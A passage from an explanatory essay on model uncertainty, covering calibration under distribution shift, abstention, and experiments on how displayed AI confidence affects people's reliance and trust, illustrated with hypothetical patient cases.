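Analysts often recalibrate a trained model on held-back data. The most common method, temperature scaling, adjusts a single number to make all of the model's probabilities more or less extreme. To measure the result, analysts group predictions by stated confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. This average is called the expected calibration error.

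*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of how reliable such methods stay under distribution shift. The researchers distorted photos in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. Temperature scaling gave low calibration error on undistorted photos, but the error rose substantially as the distortion grew. Ensembles did better under heavy distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit. The researchers also tested networks trained on handwritten digits with images from a different dataset. Most methods still gave confident predictions, all of which were necessarily wrong.

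Artificial distortions may be a poor guide to the changes that occur in practice. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) therefore trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, including mammograms from a different scanner, tissue samples with a different stain, and wildlife photos from new places. Ensembles again improved calibration on both familiar and shifted data, as did starting from a foundation model (a large network already trained on a broad collection of images) instead of training from scratch.

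For single models, the most effective measure was to add a few images unrelated to the task, such as pictures of textures, to the calibration data. Recent methods designed specifically for shifted data were not necessarily better than simpler ones. Measures that improved calibration on shifted data often worsened it on familiar data. A hospital would have to choose which kind of data to favor without knowing how much its patients will change.

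Recalibration on familiar data still fails when the shift is severe. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) finds that it helps with mild image distortions but can leave a model worse calibrated than before under severe ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that classify satellite images. Under heavy simulated cloud, one model had a calibration error of 0.400 before recalibration by temperature scaling and 0.403 after, so its stated confidence was off by about 40 percentage points on average. Ensembles helped only partly. Replacing the model's final layer with a Gaussian process, a method that tends to be less confident far from its training data, roughly halved the overconfidence.

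In tests since 2019, ensembles and foundation models have reduced miscalibration, but none of the methods tested guarantees calibration on data that differ from the calibration set. The surest remedy is to collect outcomes in the new setting and use them to recalibrate the model. This takes time, since a hospital would need about 320 patients with a predicted risk of 30 percent to check that figure to within 5 percentage points.

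For patients like Clara, the new outcomes would have to come from the charts, because her 30 percent would look perfectly calibrated if it were checked against the billing codes.

### Declining to answer

A model can also abstain, giving no prediction when its confidence is below some threshold and leaving the case to a person. The aim is for the remaining predictions to be more accurate. In the digit experiment by Ovadia and colleagues, the method that was least accurate on ordinary test images made the most accurate confident predictions once the images were distorted. An analyst who plans to use abstention might therefore prefer that method to one with a better overall score.

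Abstention improves the final decisions only if the person does better than the model would on the cases it declines. Suppose a model answers 80 percent of cases with 95 percent accuracy and would get 60 percent of the others right. Without abstention, its accuracy would be 88 percent. If doctors take over the declined cases and get 70 percent of them right, overall accuracy rises to 90 percent. If they find the same cases hard and get only 55 percent right, it falls to 87 percent.

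The right measure of uncertainty depends on what abstention is for. Jiménez and colleagues cite research showing that abstention works better when it is based on total uncertainty than on epistemic uncertainty alone, which makes sense if the aim is to avoid errors of any kind. A rule based on total uncertainty would decline Anna's, Ben's and Clara's cases. But passing Anna's case to a doctor helps only if the doctor knows something that is not in her readings. A rule based on epistemic uncertainty would ideally decline only Ben's case, where a specialist or another test is most likely to help.

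Neither rule protects against errors that leave the model confident. A model that underestimates risk because its training data contained missed diagnoses will not abstain. The digit experiment suggests that a model may also fail to abstain on a patient unlike any in its training data.

If we treat estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds, as Jiménez and colleagues advise, a high estimate is a reason to stop and investigate, but the true uncertainty may be high even when the estimate is low. For safety-critical work, they also recommend using several methods, because each captures different parts of the uncertainty. They recommend assessing systematic error separately in such work, through held-back data or expert knowledge, though only expert knowledge would help in Clara's case.

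### Does showing confidence improve decisions?

Even an accurate statement of uncertainty is useful only if people act on it sensibly. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested this with 72 people who received predictions from a model. Seeing the model's confidence helped them calibrate their trust, and they followed its advice more when its confidence was above 80 percent and less when it was below 60. Their decisions were no more accurate, however. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), which reviews such studies, the participants also struggled with the cases on which the model had low confidence, so when they knew to doubt the model, they had no better prediction of their own.

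Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) had a more positive result in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*. In an online experiment with 445 people, those who saw calibrated uncertainty for each prediction made better decisions than those who saw only the predictions. In a second experiment, several ways of displaying the uncertainty helped. The two teams' results are compatible because the benefit depends on what people know that the model does not.

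Stated confidence can do harm when it is wrong. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle, then saw advice from a simulated AI labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right for half the puzzles. After people saw the advice, their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the label matched the correctness of the advice, but by only 2 points when the label was misleading. People often accepted wrong advice labelled high confidence and rejected correct advice labelled low confidence.

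The 20-point gain probably overstates what calibration can achieve in practice. In this experiment, "calibrated" advice was always right when confidence was high and always wrong when it was low, so people could decide whether to accept an answer almost from the label alone. A real calibrated system is still wrong one time in ten when its confidence is 90 percent. The "miscalibrated" advice was always wrong when confidence was high and always right when it was low. The experiment also had no condition without confidence labels, so it cannot show how much the labels contributed to the gain.

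People do not always become more cautious when they see that a prediction is uncertain. In *When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (2020), participants made an estimate, saw a model's prediction and then revised their estimate. Their revised estimates were closest to the prediction when its stated uncertainty was small. But even when the stated uncertainty was large, they were at least as close as those of people who saw no uncertainty. One possible reason is that displaying any uncertainty, large or small, makes a model look more competent.

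The format of stated uncertainty also affects how people use it, although no format has ensured that they use it well. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) reports that presenting calibrated uncertainty as a frequency, such as "7 out of 10", helped people match their confidence to the correctness of their decisions in some situations, but they still relied on the AI too much.

With language models, designers also have to decide which part of an answer the uncertainty refers to. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, divided 192 people into four groups and gave each person eight medical questions with a language model's answers, half of them wrong. One group saw no stated uncertainty. The other three saw it for the whole answer, each reasoning step or each word, respectively.

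Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the model more often. Showing uncertainty for each reasoning step made them less confident in their own answers, but also less likely to check the facts elsewhere. No version reliably improved accuracy. The researchers did not select answers for the quality of their uncertainty estimates, and current language models often assign high confidence to wrong answers. The results therefore apply to the displays users are likely to see today, and better estimates might help more.

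### Does admitting uncertainty lower trust?

Organizations may hesitate to publish uncertainty for fear of losing the public's trust. In 2020, van der Bles and others tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, who read about topics such as unemployment and climate change. Stating uncertainty about a figure lowered trust only a little, and mostly when the text expressed it in words instead of as a numerical range. The experiments used facts and statistics in news-like texts, not an AI's predictions.

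The effect seems larger when a language model expresses doubt about its own answer. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but…", people had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often. They also answered more questions correctly, so the loss of trust was useful. Impersonal wording, such as "there is uncertainty, but…", had a weaker effect.

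Other research is less encouraging. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* reviews work in which hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate, because they rejected correct answers as well as wrong ones. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* finds mixed results. In one study, showing high uncertainty about a model's inputs sharply reduced trust. In another, stating a confidence level had little effect on people who also knew the model's accuracy on held-out data.

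Lower trust can be appropriate. A doctor should put less trust in Ben's 30 percent than in Anna's, and less still in Clara's. The important question is whether trust falls for the predictions that are less reliable, and most of these experiments told people how uncertain a prediction was without telling them why.

### Telling people why a model is uncertain

Few studies have tested whether knowing the kind of uncertainty changes people's decisions. In *Balancing the Unknown* (2025), Holstein, Böcking and colleagues ran two experiments on estimating house prices, each with 80 people. Participants made a first estimate, saw a price range from a simulated AI and revised their estimate. The researchers measured reliance by dividing the change in a person's estimate by the gap between their first estimate and the AI's. Someone who started at $200,000, saw a range centred on $300,000 and settled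 on $250,000 would have a reliance of 0.5.

In the first experiment, half the participants were told that the range was wide because house prices vary, and half were told that it was wide because the AI had seen too few similar houses. Everyone had to pass a test on the explanation before starting. Reliance fell as the range widened, but the stated reason made no significant difference. When a participant's first estimate lay outside the range, widening the range by 30 percent of the price on each side lowered reliance by about 0.10 if the stated reason was variation in prices and 0.15 if it was the AI's lack of knowledge. With 40 people in each group, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

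In the second experiment, one group saw only a single range, while the other also saw separate ratings of the two kinds of uncertainty, from "very low" to "very high". Average reliance was 0.48 without the ratings and 0.45 with them, again not a significant difference. In an exploratory analysis, people who saw the ratings rejected the advice outright more often when either kind of uncertainty was high. Holstein and colleagues take this as a sign of more critical evaluation, but the other group never saw words like "very high", so the wording alone could explain the difference. The researchers did not measure whether any of these responses led to better estimates.

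In a larger experiment, reported in *More Than Confidence Scores*, Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026) asked 240 people to predict health insurance costs with the help of an AI. Showing either kind of uncertainty reduced reliance on the AI compared with showing none, but contrary to the finding above, noise reduced it more than the model's lack of knowledge did. People were slightly more satisfied with the system when it disclosed its uncertainty, even though they relied on it less.

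If the result holds up, people may be giving noise too much weight, relative to lack of knowledge, when they decide whether to abandon a forecast. Noise is a poor reason to abandon a well-founded forecast such as Anna's, because the user's own guess is subject to the same noise. Lack of knowledge is a better reason, since the user or a specialist may know something the model has not learned.

Neither team told participants that the labels behind a prediction might be wrong. To test how people respond to that information, researchers could show doctors three forecasts of 30 percent, explain where each one came from, and record whether the doctors accept the risk, order another test or ask for the charts.
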